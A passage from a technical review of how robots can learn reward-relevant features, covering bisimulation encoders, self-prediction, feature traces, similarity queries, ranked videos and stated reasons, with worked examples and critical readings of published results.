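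DBC kept its performance when circles moved or videos played behind the robots, and an encoder trained with circles also worked with videos it had never seen. In a photorealistic driving simulator, DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 107 for DeepMDP and 123 for SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learned directly from the images. But DBC's collisions were more severe than DeepMDP's, and the training curves came from only three runs.

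Zhang and colleagues also explain when such features can be reused. A bisimulation representation keeps everything that causally affects the reward it was built on, so it also works for any other reward that depends only on those causes. In the experiments, features learned for walking worked for standing and running. Zhang and colleagues expect them to fail for picking up objects, because a reward for walking doesn't train the encoder to represent the objects.

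### When the reward is itself learned

The experiments with DBC used rewards from the simulator. A robot that learns its reward from comparisons has no such reward at the start. It could use its current reward model instead, but then the model's errors would shape the encoder.

If the learned reward is always within e of the true one, the bisimulation distance is off by at most 2e. To see this, let Δ be the largest error in the distance. The difference in reward between two states is off by at most 2e, so the recursion gives Δ ≤ (1 − c) · 2e + cΔ, which simplifies to Δ ≤ 2e. But e must bound the error in every state, including the unfamiliar ones where Tien and colleagues found that learned rewards were worst.

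Even a small e can change which differences the encoder treats as most important. Let c be 0.99, and suppose the reward model wrongly adds 0.05 at every moment when a red poster hangs on the wall. Two scenes that differ only in the poster are then 0.05 apart, because the error persists. Two scenes that differ only in whether the mug is above the laptop for a single moment, and are identical afterwards, are 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 apart. The encoder would therefore place the first pair more than three times as far apart as the second, although only the mug's position poses a real danger.

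Omitting a relevant feature may be worse. A reward model that has learned about tilt but not about the laptop assigns a distance of zero to two scenes in which the mug is equally upright, even if the mug is near the laptop in one and far from it in the other. Training then gives both scenes the same encoding. If the reward model reads only the encoder's output, it cannot learn to distinguish them from later comparisons about the laptop. The designer could avoid this by letting the reward model read the original images or by adding other training losses to the encoder, but neither remedy selects relevant features by itself.

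Early in reward learning, a reward model that has seen little feedback could easily produce rewards that are rare or nearly constant. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021) show in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* that bisimulation features can collapse under such rewards, because most states then appear equivalent. They also found that the feature vectors can grow without limit, and fixed this by capping their length.

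To prevent collapse, they trained the encoder to support *inverse dynamics*, which means inferring the robot's action from the representations before and after it. They also gave the policy an extra reward for reaching states that its model predicted badly. Neither addition needs the task reward. However, inverse dynamics preserves what the robot controls, which is a poor guide to what people care about, as the traffic-light case shows.

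Another problem is that DBC's distance depends on the current policy. Luo and colleagues point out that this distance is not guaranteed to exclude noise, even under an optimal policy, unless the policy itself ignores the noise. If the arm tips the mug a little whenever a bus passes, scenes with and without a bus lead to different rewards, so the encoder has to distinguish them.

### Five methods in 370 configurations

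Luo and colleagues (2025) tested how much bisimulation-style losses contribute in practice. They compared five methods that learn bisimulation-style distances, including DBC, with two simpler baselines, SAC and DeepMDP, the second of which has losses for predicting rewards and representations. The 370 configurations combined simulated control tasks with various kinds of noise. In some, the robot received numerical measurements with random numbers added, and in others it received camera images with photographs, videos or random pixels in the background.

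They measured the robots' rewards and also checked the encoders directly. Their *denoising factor* is

(N − P) / (N + P),

where P is the average distance between representations of the same task state under different noise, and N is the average distance between representations of randomly chosen observations. An encoder that ignores the noise completely has P = 0 and scores 1. If the noise moves a representation one third as far as a random change of scene does, the score is 0.5.

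SimSR did best on most tasks with numerical measurements, and RAP did best on most tasks with images. SAC and DeepMDP were competitive throughout, while DBC did worst overall. Greyscale video, the usual background in earlier tests, was not much harder for SAC and DeepMDP than a plain background. Good results with greyscale video are therefore weak evidence that an encoder has learned to ignore distractions.

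Much of the better methods' advantage came from other components. Layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of a network's outputs, raised DeepMDP's score on a difficult turning task from 168 to 926 out of 1,000, slightly above SimSR's original 885. SimSR's performance also depended heavily on its self-prediction loss.

To isolate the effect of the distance loss, the researchers trained a separate encoder on that loss alone while an ordinary SAC agent collected the data. Encoders trained this way removed some noise, but less than encoders trained only on self-prediction. When added to self-prediction, the distance loss generally brought no improvement, and reward prediction helped only a little.

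This looks promising for reward learning, because self-prediction needs no reward. But the comparison used six tasks with numerical measurements, where the noise was drawn afresh at every step. Keeping such noise doesn't help self-prediction, because nothing can predict it. Cars outside a window move smoothly and a poster doesn't move at all, so both are easier to predict, and the result may not carry over to them. The study also concentrated on simulated movement, used SAC as the base for every method, and left other kinds of control for later work.

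### Fewer labels, or better features?

*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) applied self-prediction to learning from preferences. Its method, REED, gives the reward model an encoder for state-action pairs, followed by a single linear layer that outputs the reward. The encoder learns to predict the representation of the next state, using all of the robot's experience as training data, whether or not anyone has judged it. The reward model then fits the preferences with the usual Bradley–Terry loss, and the two steps repeat as the policy improves.

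Simulated teachers supplied the preferences. The table compares a standard method, PEBBLE, with a version that adds REED. A score of 1 means the policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 labels | PEBBLE with REED, 50 labels | PEBBLE, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged walking | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Running | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

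Metcalf and colleagues describe this as an order-of-magnitude improvement in sample efficiency. The scores support that clearly for four-legged walking, nearly for two-legged walking and less well for running, and they varied considerably between runs. A second version of REED, which uses a contrastive loss, did better on running (0.70) but worse than plain PEBBLE on four-legged walking (0.31). The gains were smaller in tasks where a robot arm handled objects. In these tasks, the version in the table often collapsed when it received numerical states, which the researchers attribute to the similarity of the observations.

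The researchers checked whether any extra training task would have helped as much as REED's. With 50 labels on two-legged walking, a task based on altered images raised the score only from 5.5% to 5.6%. REED beat it at every amount of feedback, so learning how the environment changes seems to matter.

It is less clear that REED made the reward model better at telling relevant features from irrelevant ones. The main experiments used standard simulated tasks without added distractors, and most of the model's input described the robot's own posture and movement. Here, an encoder can reduce the need for labels just by arranging useful measurements in a convenient form. In the terms of Bobu and colleagues, it can make features *easily* recoverable without removing any.

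The red and blue boxes show why one achievement is possible without the other. A box keeps both its size and its colour from one moment to the next, so both are perfectly predictable. Self-prediction therefore doesn't favour encoding size over colour, and the comparisons still fit either a reward for redness or a reward for size. The colour swap of Hwang and colleagues would be a more informative test. If REED still ranked the swapped pairs correctly with few labels, that would be evidence that its features were more relevant.

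### Newer methods and the reward they need

Work from 2026 improves on several of these methods, but the newer methods that are better at judging relevance still start from known rewards. VIBES, by Freed and colleagues, replaces pixel reconstruction with two requirements. The representation must predict the reward, and it must predict the next representation as accurately as the full history of images and actions does. To check the second requirement, they train an adversary network on the full history. If the adversary predicts better, the representation has lost something useful, and training reduces the gap.

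They prove that, under ideal conditions, the best solutions group together only histories that are bisimilar. They also note that this does not force the encoder to discard distractors, because an encoder that keeps the whole history meets both requirements. A separate bottleneck pushes the encoder to discard information. The encoder adds a fixed amount of random noise to a vector of fixed length, which limits how much information can pass through. The two requirements therefore make the representation sufficient, and the bottleneck pushes it towards being minimal.

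VIBES achieved the highest average return on a standard set of control tasks with strong visual distractors. On robot manipulation in realistic indoor scenes, its performance did not differ significantly from that of a version of Dreamer with more than three times as many learned parameters. VIBES needs the reward at every step of training, so a mistaken reward would also change what counts as sufficient.

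CausalDreamer, which sorts the contents of each frame by controllability and relevance to reward, also needs recorded rewards. Jha and colleagues trained it on 200 tasks with a true reward for every step. On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, it raised planning performance from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks, and from 0.246 to 0.307 on versions with a changed background, object or maze. In entirely new environments, neither it nor the original model did meaningfully better than random actions.

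The reward predictor used during planning has access to all four of CausalDreamer's groups, including the irrelevant ones, so the sorting doesn't stop predicted rewards from depending on the background.

Wang and colleagues' *Denoised MDPs* sorts information by the same two criteria. It learns by reconstructing images, so it still uses some of its capacity to represent the background, as Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026) point out in *CF-JEPA*.

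CF-JEPA, by Byrd and colleagues, learns from recorded images and actions, without reconstruction or rewards. It divides each representation into a controllable part of 128 numbers and an uncontrollable part of 64. The model learns to predict each part's future from that part, with the robot's action as an extra input only for the controllable part. Training also makes it easy to infer the action from changes in the controllable part and hard to infer it from changes in the uncontrollable part. A further loss spreads the representations out to prevent collapse. To act, the robot plans movements that bring the controllable part closer to that of a given goal image.

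The researchers compared CF-JEPA with LeWM, which relies on self-prediction and the spreading loss, and with SMWM, which adds inverse dynamics but does not divide the representation. The table gives success rates with two coloured rectangles added to the scene.

| Task | LeWM | SMWM | CF-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a jointed arm to a target | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Pushing a block into place | 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
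| Moving a cube with a robot arm | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Navigating two rooms | 0.33 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Inverse dynamics accounts for most of the gain on three of the tasks, and the division helps mainly on the first. The division helped more when the researchers added further distractors. Success on block pushing then fell to 0.27 for SMWM but only to 0.57 for CF-JEPA. This robustness came with weaker performance on clean images, where CF-JEPA reached 0.61 with the jointed arm, compared with 0.86 for LeWM. LeWM's results also suggest that self-prediction does not reliably cope with visual distractors when no reward helps shape the representation.

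CF-JEPA can be trained before the owner has given any feedback, as reward learning requires. But its controllable part could easily leave out the laptop's position, much as the action-based encoder of Rakelly and colleagues did not capture the falling fruit. The hand's positions before and after a movement are enough to infer the action, so training does not require that part to record where the laptop is. The designer could let the reward model use the uncontrollable part as well, but that part also contains the traffic.

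## Asking people to teach the features

A robot can't learn from recordings of its own movements whether the laptop belongs in the representation, but its owner could tell it at once. Comparisons and demonstrations are awkward ways to tell it, because each one combines everything she cares about. Bobu and Peng observe that people give demonstrations to teach a robot how to do a task, so the robot learns what matters in the task only as a by-product. Researchers have therefore developed kinds of feedback that teach the representation directly. A person can guide the robot's arm to show one feature, judge which trajectories are alike, or rank videos to tune an image encoder.

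### Guiding the arm away from the laptop

In their 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues ask the owner to teach the laptop feature with a *feature trace*. She places the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guides it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She only has to make sure that the feature never increases along the way. This avoids asking her for the feature's value at many positions of the hand. People are unreliable at giving such numbers, and a network would need a great many of them.

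Every state in a trace should then have at least as high a value as every later state. A trace of five states gives 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 ordered pairs, and a trace of *m* states gives m(m − 1)/2. The traces in the experiments had 31 states on average, and a trace of that length gives 465 pairs. The person supplies all of these in a single movement, although the order of the 30 neighbouring pairs implies the rest.

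The feature itself is a neural network φ that takes in a state and outputs one number. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards:

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)).

The loss has two parts:

L = −Σ_ordered log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ_equal [ log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s) ].

The ordered pairs come from within each trace. Each equal pair consists of the starting states of two different traces, or their final states, because by default all traces should start at the same high value and end at the same low one. An equal pair contributes least when P is one half. If the network gives two starting states the values 0.9 and 0.5, P is 0.60 and the pair contributes 1.43, compared with 1.39 when the values match. Ten traces of average length give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equal ones, so Bobu and colleagues repeated the equal pairs in the data and set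 λ to 10.

The equal pairs help to keep out irrelevant detail. Within one trace, anything that changes steadily can explain the order. If the hand sinks as it moves left, "higher" and "further right" fit just as well as "closer to the laptop". But if the owner starts some traces high above the laptop and others just above it, the network has to give all these starting states the same value, which discourages it from using height. Traces that leave the laptop in different directions discourage it from using left-right position. The same kind of variation would have separated size from colour in the toy boxes, but here the owner can create it herself. She has to think of doing so, and Bobu and colleagues note that the method works best when her traces cover diverse parts of the space.

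Even with an expert's traces, networks that received a full description of the arm and the objects frequently picked up spurious correlations. That description takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant. The researchers cut the input to 36 numbers and trained each feature on either the 27 position coordinates or the 9 numbers for the hand's orientation. They also tried an automatic rule for choosing between the two, which was right about 85% of the time and made the feature worse when it was wrong. So the designer still contributed some knowledge of what was relevant.

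With this help, an expert taught a real arm six features, including the distance to the laptop, the height above the table and the tilt of the cup. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one on 10,000 states from the arm's whole range, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the laptop and table features. A feature that penalises passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and the network still learned only its general shape. It learned the finer structure once the researchers reduced the input to the nine relevant coordinates.

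### From taught features to a reward

Bobu and colleagues call their full method *feature expansive reward learning*, or FERL. When the earlier test on a person's push suggests that a feature is missing, the robot pauses and asks for traces. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, then uses the original push to update the weights.

They tried this on three tasks in which the robot had two features and lacked a third. The baseline network learned the reward from demonstrations, using the raw coordinates and the two known features. It received more data than FERL because demonstrations averaged 61 states. FERL's reward was still closer to the true one at every amount of data, and the movements planned with it were significantly better. The baseline did not improve steadily with more demonstrations.

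The experiment gave one of the known features, the tilt of the cup, a true weight of zero to test whether the methods would ignore it. This test was easier for FERL than for the baseline, which had to work out from the demonstrations that tilt was irrelevant. FERL's rule for corrections changes only one weight at a time, and after a lesson it changes the new feature's weight, so the push could hardly teach the robot a false preference about tilt.

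Traces also cover places that good demonstrations avoid. A person's traces start near the laptop, where the reward is lowest. When she demonstrates the task, she keeps the mug away from the laptop, so a network trained on her demonstrations gets little data from that region.

In a harder version, the robot started with no features. An expert taught it one, two or three features with up to ten traces each, then gave one demonstration per feature to set the weights. The baseline received up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. It behaved as well as FERL when the reward depended only on height above the table, which is a single coordinate. With two or three features, FERL's behaviour was significantly better.

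### What novices could teach

Twelve people new to the method then taught three features each, with ten traces per feature. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one. Their features were far better than an untrained network's, and their errors did not differ significantly from the expert's (p = 0.096). With so few participants, this doesn't show that they taught as well as the expert. Several said they knew which traces to give but found the mouse frustrating.

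The researchers built rewards on the novices' features, with an expert supplying the corrections or demonstrations that set the weights. When the robot lacked only one feature, the novice's version of it gave a significantly better reward than the baseline. When novices taught all the features, FERL had no reliable advantage. The comparison favoured the baseline, which learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm. Bobu and colleagues expect better results from people who can hold the real robot, but errors in several features probably compound, and the owner of a new household robot might have to teach many features.

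The robot also has to judge whether a newly taught feature is good enough to use. Bobu and Peng point out that a badly learned feature can be hard to tell from a missing one, although a robot with a poor laptop feature needs more traces around the laptop and a robot without one needs a new lesson. People may be able to help with this judgement, since participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. Bobu and colleagues suggest showing people the learned feature, or behaviour based on it, and letting them accept or reject it.

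A more basic limitation is that the researchers told participants which features to teach. An owner at home would first have to realise that the laptop is what bothers her, and then think of movements that isolate it. If she feels uneasy about the robot without knowing why, she has no feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues say that comfort may be too abstract to teach this way. They also expect people to find hard constraints cumbersome, since a rule is either kept or broken, with no gradual change between the two.

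### Choosing the two most alike

*SIRL* removes the need to name features. The owner watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike, without explaining why. The method assumes that two trajectories seem alike to her when they match in everything she cares about, even if the movements look different.

The encoder φ turns a whole trajectory into a short vector, and the distance between two trajectories is d(A, B) = ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖². For an alike pair A and P and an odd one out N, the *triplet loss* is

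ℓ(A, P, N) = max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0 ).

It is zero once A is closer to P than to N by at least the margin α. The two members of the alike pair are interchangeable, so the full loss is ℓ(A, P, N) + ℓ(P, A, N).

Suppose the arm passes the laptop on the left in one trajectory, on the right in another, and over it in a third. The owner pairs the left and right trajectories. If the margin is 1 and the encoder outputs a single number, training might change the encoding as follows (the numbers are invented).

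| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding of left, over, right | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 2.5, 0.5 |
| d(left, right) | 4 | 0.25 |
| d(left, over) | 1 | 6.25 |
| d(right, over) | 1 | 4 |
| Loss | (4 − 1 + 1) + (4 − 1 + 1) = 8 | 0 |

At first the encoder records sideways position, which puts the dangerous path between the two safe ones. After training, it records something closer to the danger to the laptop. Left and right still differ slightly, and because the loss is already zero, more training on this triplet won't shrink that difference. The method therefore reduces the influence of irrelevant details without necessarily removing them.

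A similarity question can distinguish between features when a preference can't. If a person who cares only about size sees a large red box, a large blue one and a small red one, they will pair the large boxes, so a single answer indicates that size matters more than colour. But someone has to include the large blue box. If the robot has only seen large red boxes and small blue ones, every set of three contains two boxes of the same kind, and pairing them is equally consistent with caring about size and caring about colour.

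People answering similarity questions also have to weigh features against each other. Suppose one path keeps the mug upright and clear of the laptop, a second keeps it clear but tilted, and a third keeps it upright but over the laptop. The first path matches the second in distance from the laptop and the third in tilt. Which pair is more alike depends on how much each difference matters to the person answering, so her answer reflects her priorities as well as her features. The researchers acknowledge that similarity questions share this problem with preference questions. They still see an advantage, because someone answering a similarity question can draw on everything she cares about across many tasks, while her reward for one task may depend on only part of it.

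### Features worse than random ones

The researchers first tested SIRL with simulated people, who knew four true features and always paired the trajectories that were closest on those features. Each trajectory was a list of 19 numbers in a small grid world, and a list of 2,037 numbers (21 states of 97 numbers each) in a simulated version of the robot arm. The encoder learned from between 100 and 1,000 similarity answers.

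One rival encoder learned by reconstructing its input. Others learned from the same number of answers as SIRL, but the questions asked for preferences, and the answers came either from one simulated person or were divided among 10 or 50 people with different rewards. Another encoder kept its random initial weights. To test the encoders, the researchers fitted a linear layer to predict the four true features from each one's output. This test is close to the standard of easy recoverability in the alignment objective of Bobu and colleagues' 2024 review. The researchers also used each encoder as the starting point for learning 20 new rewards from up to 190 comparisons each.

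With 1,000 answers, SIRL did best on both tests in both environments. It needed most of those answers on the arm, where after 100 answers, rewards built on its features were no better than those built on random features.

The encoders trained on preferences often did worse than the random encoder. The researchers suggest that preferences can teach features that merely correlate with the training data, and that starting from a wrong bias is worse than starting from none. The mug's earlier weights suggest a further cause. A path with a laptop feature of 0.2 and no tilt has a reward of −5 × 0.2 = −1, and so does a path with a tilt of 0.5 that stays clear of the laptop. An encoder can predict this owner's choices without distinguishing the two paths. If the next owner minds only tilt, the encoder may already have lost the information needed to learn her preferences, whereas random features would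 probably have kept some of it in scrambled form.

Asking many people should help, because someone else would distinguish the two paths, but each person then answers fewer questions. In the grid world, dividing the questions among 50 people gave features that predicted the true ones less well than random features did. Asking ten people worked better than asking 50 or one.

These simulations suit SIRL in some ways. The simulated people made no mistakes, and the new rewards were always weighted sums of the same four features that determined similarity. A real person might judge similarity by a movement's overall shape but reward something else. The comparison counts also understate the total feedback, because they leave out the similarity answers collected before the first preference. Collecting those answers makes sense mainly if many people or tasks share the encoder.

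### Ten people and two features

For the study with people, the researchers simplified the arm's world to two features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions, and the researchers trained a single encoder on all the answers. They then gave each participant a situation and a matching preference, for example that there is smoke in the kitchen, so the robot should stay high above the table. Each participant answered 100 preference questions according to that preference, 70 for fitting the reward and 30 for testing it.

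SIRL's encoder predicted the two features about twice as well as a random encoder. Rewards built on SIRL's encoder also predicted people's preferences significantly better (p = 0.025), but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The study compared SIRL only with the random encoder, so it doesn't show whether real similarity answers work better than the same number of real preferences.

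Some participants reported trouble trading off the two features, as the tilted mug example would suggest. Others found that their judgement of similarity changed with the angle from which they viewed the arm. Answer times varied between questions, and the researchers propose using them to estimate how much to trust each answer.

In a further test, the researchers trained the encoder on nine people's similarity answers and then used it to learn the tenth person's reward. It still outperformed random features (p = 0.043), which suggests that a new owner might not have to answer any similarity questions. However, the researchers had described the same two features to everyone before the study, and they say they almost "engineered" the participants' internal representation. The result therefore shows that strangers can share an encoder when they attend to the same things, but not how often they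 do. A fairer test would need people who already live with a robot and have their own concerns about it.

### Tuning an image encoder with ranked videos

Both FERL and SIRL worked from coordinates of the joints and objects. With camera images, an encoder has far more irrelevant detail to discard. In *What Matters to You?*, Tian and colleagues address this with *representation-aligned preference-based learning*, or RAPL. It starts from an image encoder already trained on a large collection of photographs and works as follows:

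1. A person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
2. The system assumes that the second-best video is more similar to the best one than the worst is.
3. It tunes the last layer of the encoder until distances between the encoded videos agree with these rankings.
4. It freezes the encoder and rewards the robot for producing images whose encodings match those of a preferred video.

To measure the distance between two videos, the system encodes every frame and finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video with those of the other. This is the Wasserstein distance again, with frames as the grains of sand. Let *c* be the cost of matching two frames, for instance a measure of the angle between their encodings, and let μ be the share of weight that the cheapest plan assigns to each match. The distance *d* is the sum of c × μ over all pairs of frames. If the person ranks video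 *i* above *j* and *j* above *k*, the model gives her ranking the probability

exp(−d(i, j)) / ( exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k)) ),

and training adjusts the encoder to raise it.

The reward for the robot's frame at time *t* is the part of this cost that belongs to that frame, with a minus sign:

r(o_t) = −Σ_t′ c(φ(o_t), φ(o⁺_t′)) · μ(t, t′),

where o⁺ is the preferred video. For a small invented case, let both videos have two frames, so that each frame carries half the weight. The robot's first frame costs 0.1 to match with the first preferred frame and 0.8 with the second. Its second frame costs 0.7 and 0.2. The cheapest plan matches first with first and second with second, so the rewards are −0.05 and −0.10. If the robot's second frame instead shows the mug above the laptop, and costs 0.9 to match with either preferred frame, its reward falls to −0.45.

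This matching ignores the order of the frames, so a video played backwards gets the same total. An owner who wants the cup rinsed before the plate can't convey this unless individual frames show which was rinsed first.

RAPL also differs from SIRL in that its rankings reflect a person's reward for one task, whereas SIRL participants judge likeness without a particular goal in mind. RAPL's encoder can therefore drop features that matter only to other people, and it may need new rankings from each of them. Tian and colleagues tested transfer between robots and left feedback from several people for later work.

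### Colours, distractors and a second robot

The 2023 experiments used simulated people, whose rankings were computed from a known reward. In the main task, a simulated arm had to push two objects into a goal area together instead of one at a time. With 150 ranked triplets, RAPL's reward led to success in about 70% of trials, much the same as the true reward. No alternative reached much more than 10% in the same amount of training. One alternative was ordinary reward learning from the same 150 triplets. Maps of the image regions that influenced its encoder highlighted the arm and the background. Doubling the feedback to 300 triplets improved this method's performance only slightly.

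Other alternatives used the same matching reward with encoders that no person had tuned. One had learned from 500 demonstrations to recognise progress towards the goal. In a simpler environment, a reward based on this kind of encoder was high even when the robot approached the goal straight through a forbidden zone. The encoder represented progress well but did not represent what the person wanted the robot to avoid.

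A harder version of the pushing task resembles the coloured-boxes problem. The table held blocks in several colours, some matching the goal area, and the simulated person cared only about shape. RAPL succeeded about 65% of the time, while the alternatives again succeeded about 10% of the time or less. RAPL's reward had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the true reward over the frames of test videos, compared with 0.26 for ordinary reward learning.

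The encoder also worked with a different robot body. Rankings of videos of one model of robot arm produced a reward that trained another model of arm about as well as the true reward did. In the simpler environment, an encoder trained on rankings of a short stick pushing objects brought that stick to a success rate of about 60%. It brought a longer stick to about 80%, because the longer stick was better suited to the task. These transfers would probably have failed if the encoder had relied on the original robot's appearance.

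Success on the main task fell gradually with less feedback, from about 65% with 100 triplets to 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. RAPL also had ten expert videos to match, which ordinary reward learning did not use. The untuned encoders had those videos too and still failed, so the videos alone can't explain RAPL's success. But no comparison combined the matching reward with an encoder from ordinary reward learning, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in feedback comes from how RAPL trains its encoder and how much from the expert videos.

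### Twenty rankings on a real arm

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) extended RAPL to a physical arm and real human rankings. Collecting 200 rankings for one task took them about a day, so they asked for only 20 and used RAPL to generate the rest.

They started with a policy that had learned three tasks from 100 human demonstrations each. It could do the tasks, but often in ways the user disliked, such as squeezing a bag of crisps in the middle. They trained RAPL's encoder on 20 rankings of the robot's own attempts, then used the resulting reward to produce 200 artificial rankings. With these they applied *direct preference optimization*, which adjusts a policy to make preferred movements more likely than rejected ones, without a separate stage of trial and error.

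For each task, the table shows the share of 15 test arrangements in which the user approved of the robot's behaviour. "Ordinary" means a reward model that was trained in the usual way and also generated artificial rankings.

| Task | Before | RAPL, 20 rankings | Ordinary, 20 rankings | Ordinary, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings used directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
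| Place a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Lift a bag by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Tian and colleagues summarise this as performance comparable to human labelling with a fifth of the feedback. The cup and bag results fit this summary, although a difference of 0.1 is only one or two trials out of 15. On the fork, RAPL fell about three trials short of human labelling. The policy also learned from 200 rankings under RAPL and only 100 under direct human labelling, and the larger number may have made up for some mistakes in the artificial rankings. RAPL's advantage over an ordinary reward model given the same 20 rankings is clearer, at about seven or eight trials for the cup, six for the fork and four or five for the bag.

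These tasks were easier for the robot than learning a new skill, because the demonstrations already covered several ways of doing each task and fine-tuning mainly had to make the robot use an acceptable one more often. The paper also defines the desired behaviour for each task in a sentence, such as holding the bag by its edges to keep the crisps whole. People can in principle use rankings to convey a preference that nobody has put into words, but testing this would require users whose preferences the researchers don't know in advance.

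## Using stated reasons and language to select features

Someone who picks the clip with the large red box could also give a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". As the box example showed, her choice alone constrains only the sum of the weights on size and redness. Her reason attributes the choice to size, and suggests that colour didn't matter, since she could have mentioned it and did not. Unlike a similarity question, this doesn't require a third clip, but the system needs a way to turn her sentence into a constraint on the reward model.

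### Swapping whatever she did not mention

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) use the features a person doesn't mention to learn her preferences. In linguistics, "pragmatic" describes what a listener infers from what a speaker chose to say or leave out. When a person prefers A to B and names the features that mattered, the system swaps the values of the other features between A and B and assumes that she would still choose the same way. For example, if she prefers a large red box to a small blue one because of its size, the system creates a comparison between a large blue box and a small red one, and labels the large blue box as preferred.

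Training on the original comparison raises w_size + w_red, and training on the new one raises w_size − w_red. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the loss for any given w_size is lowest when w_red is zero. If several unmentioned features differ, the system swaps every combination of them, so five such features give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 extra comparisons. The system exchanges values only between the two items the person is comparing. Inserting other values would assume that the feature never matters to her, which is a much stronger interpretation of her not mentioning it.

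The method also asks which item is better on each feature separately, for example whether she prefers the size of mushroom A or of mushroom B. The full loss is

(1 − β) · L_items + β · L_features,

where both parts use the Bradley–Terry formula and β = 0.5 worked best. This requires a known list of features and a reward that adds up one term per feature. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some preferences don't divide this way. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about bounciness or colour as such.

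They tested the method on mushrooms with six features, such as smell and texture, using simulated people who cared about one, three or all six. With few comparisons, the combined method gave more accurate rewards than ordinary comparisons or either addition alone. Its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered, which makes sense because that left the most irrelevant features to swap.

Thirty-six people then judged mushrooms, 12 for each kind of question, and the results resembled those of the simulation. The 12 who gave reasons did not report significantly more frustration or take significantly longer than those who only compared mushrooms. People who judged every feature without giving reasons did take longer and were more frustrated, although they had less to do. With only 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference in effort.

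A second test used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study of flight booking, such as "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". GPT-4 converted each description into a list of relevant features. The method still produced more accurate rewards from fewer examples than learning from ordinary comparisons did.

Swapping can mislead the robot even when every answer is true. Suppose the mug's owner prefers a tilted path round the laptop to a level path over it, "because it keeps away from the laptop". Swapping the tilt gives a level path round the laptop and a tilted path over it. She would prefer the first, so the invented label is correct. But under her true reward she would choose the path round the laptop 77% of the time in the original comparison and 94% in the new one, while both choices are recorded as certain. The loss is then lowest at a tilt weight of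 zero, although the true weight is −2. Zero is closer to the truth than the positive weight the original comparison alone would favour, but the robot still learns that tilt doesn't matter, when she meant only that the laptop mattered more. Asking her directly about tilt would correct this.

### Projecting a trajectory onto the reason

ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang and colleagues tested on the coloured cubes, needs no list of features. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ. A trainable encoder turns each trajectory into a vector φ of the same length, and the reward is φ · θ. The method splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a remainder at right angles to it:

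φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.

For a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, let θ = (1, 0) and ψ = (1, 1).

| Trajectory | φ | Part along the reason | Remainder | Reward from each part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks large red box | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| Picks small blue box | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 and −1 | 0 |

The large red box's reward is 3 points higher, so the Bradley–Terry probability that it is preferred is 0.95, and ordinary training has little left to correct. But only 1 of those 3 points comes from the part of the difference that lies along the stated reason.

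ReCouPLe first applies the Bradley–Terry loss to that part alone. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, so training tries to widen the lead. A second term constrains the remainder, in one of two ways:

- The equality version penalises the squared difference between the remainders' rewards, here (1 − (−1))² = 4. This suits clips that differ in little besides the stated reason.
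- The inequality version asks only that the lead along the reason exceed the lead in the remainder. Its loss here is −ln[e¹ / (e¹ + e²)], or about 1.31, plus the ordinary loss on the total reward. This suits clips that differ in other ways that count.

If training moves the two encodings to (3.5, 2.5) and (0.5, −0.5), the total lead is still 3, but it now lies entirely along the reason and the equality penalty is zero. A third term limits the share of the reward that can lie along the reason, so that the remainder keeps some information about the task. The constraint on the remainder matters most. In the two-task experiments, removing it reduced average accuracy after the colour swap from 87% to 73%, and removing the third term as well made no further difference.

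### Swapped colours, backgrounds and a new task

The table shows accuracy on the picking task in the robot simulator ManiSkill after the colour swap. "Reason as extra loss" adapts Pragmatic Feature Preferences. It trains the model to score the preferred clip higher along ψ but leaves the remainder unconstrained.

| Input and number of training tasks | Comparisons only, all tasks | Reason as extra loss | ReCouPLe, equality | ReCouPLe, inequality |
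|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, two | 60% | 62% | 82% | 63% |
| Numbers, four | 71% | 70% | 77% | 60% |
| Images, two | 17% | 29% | 71% | 43% |
| Images, four | 53% | 81% | 96% | 96% |

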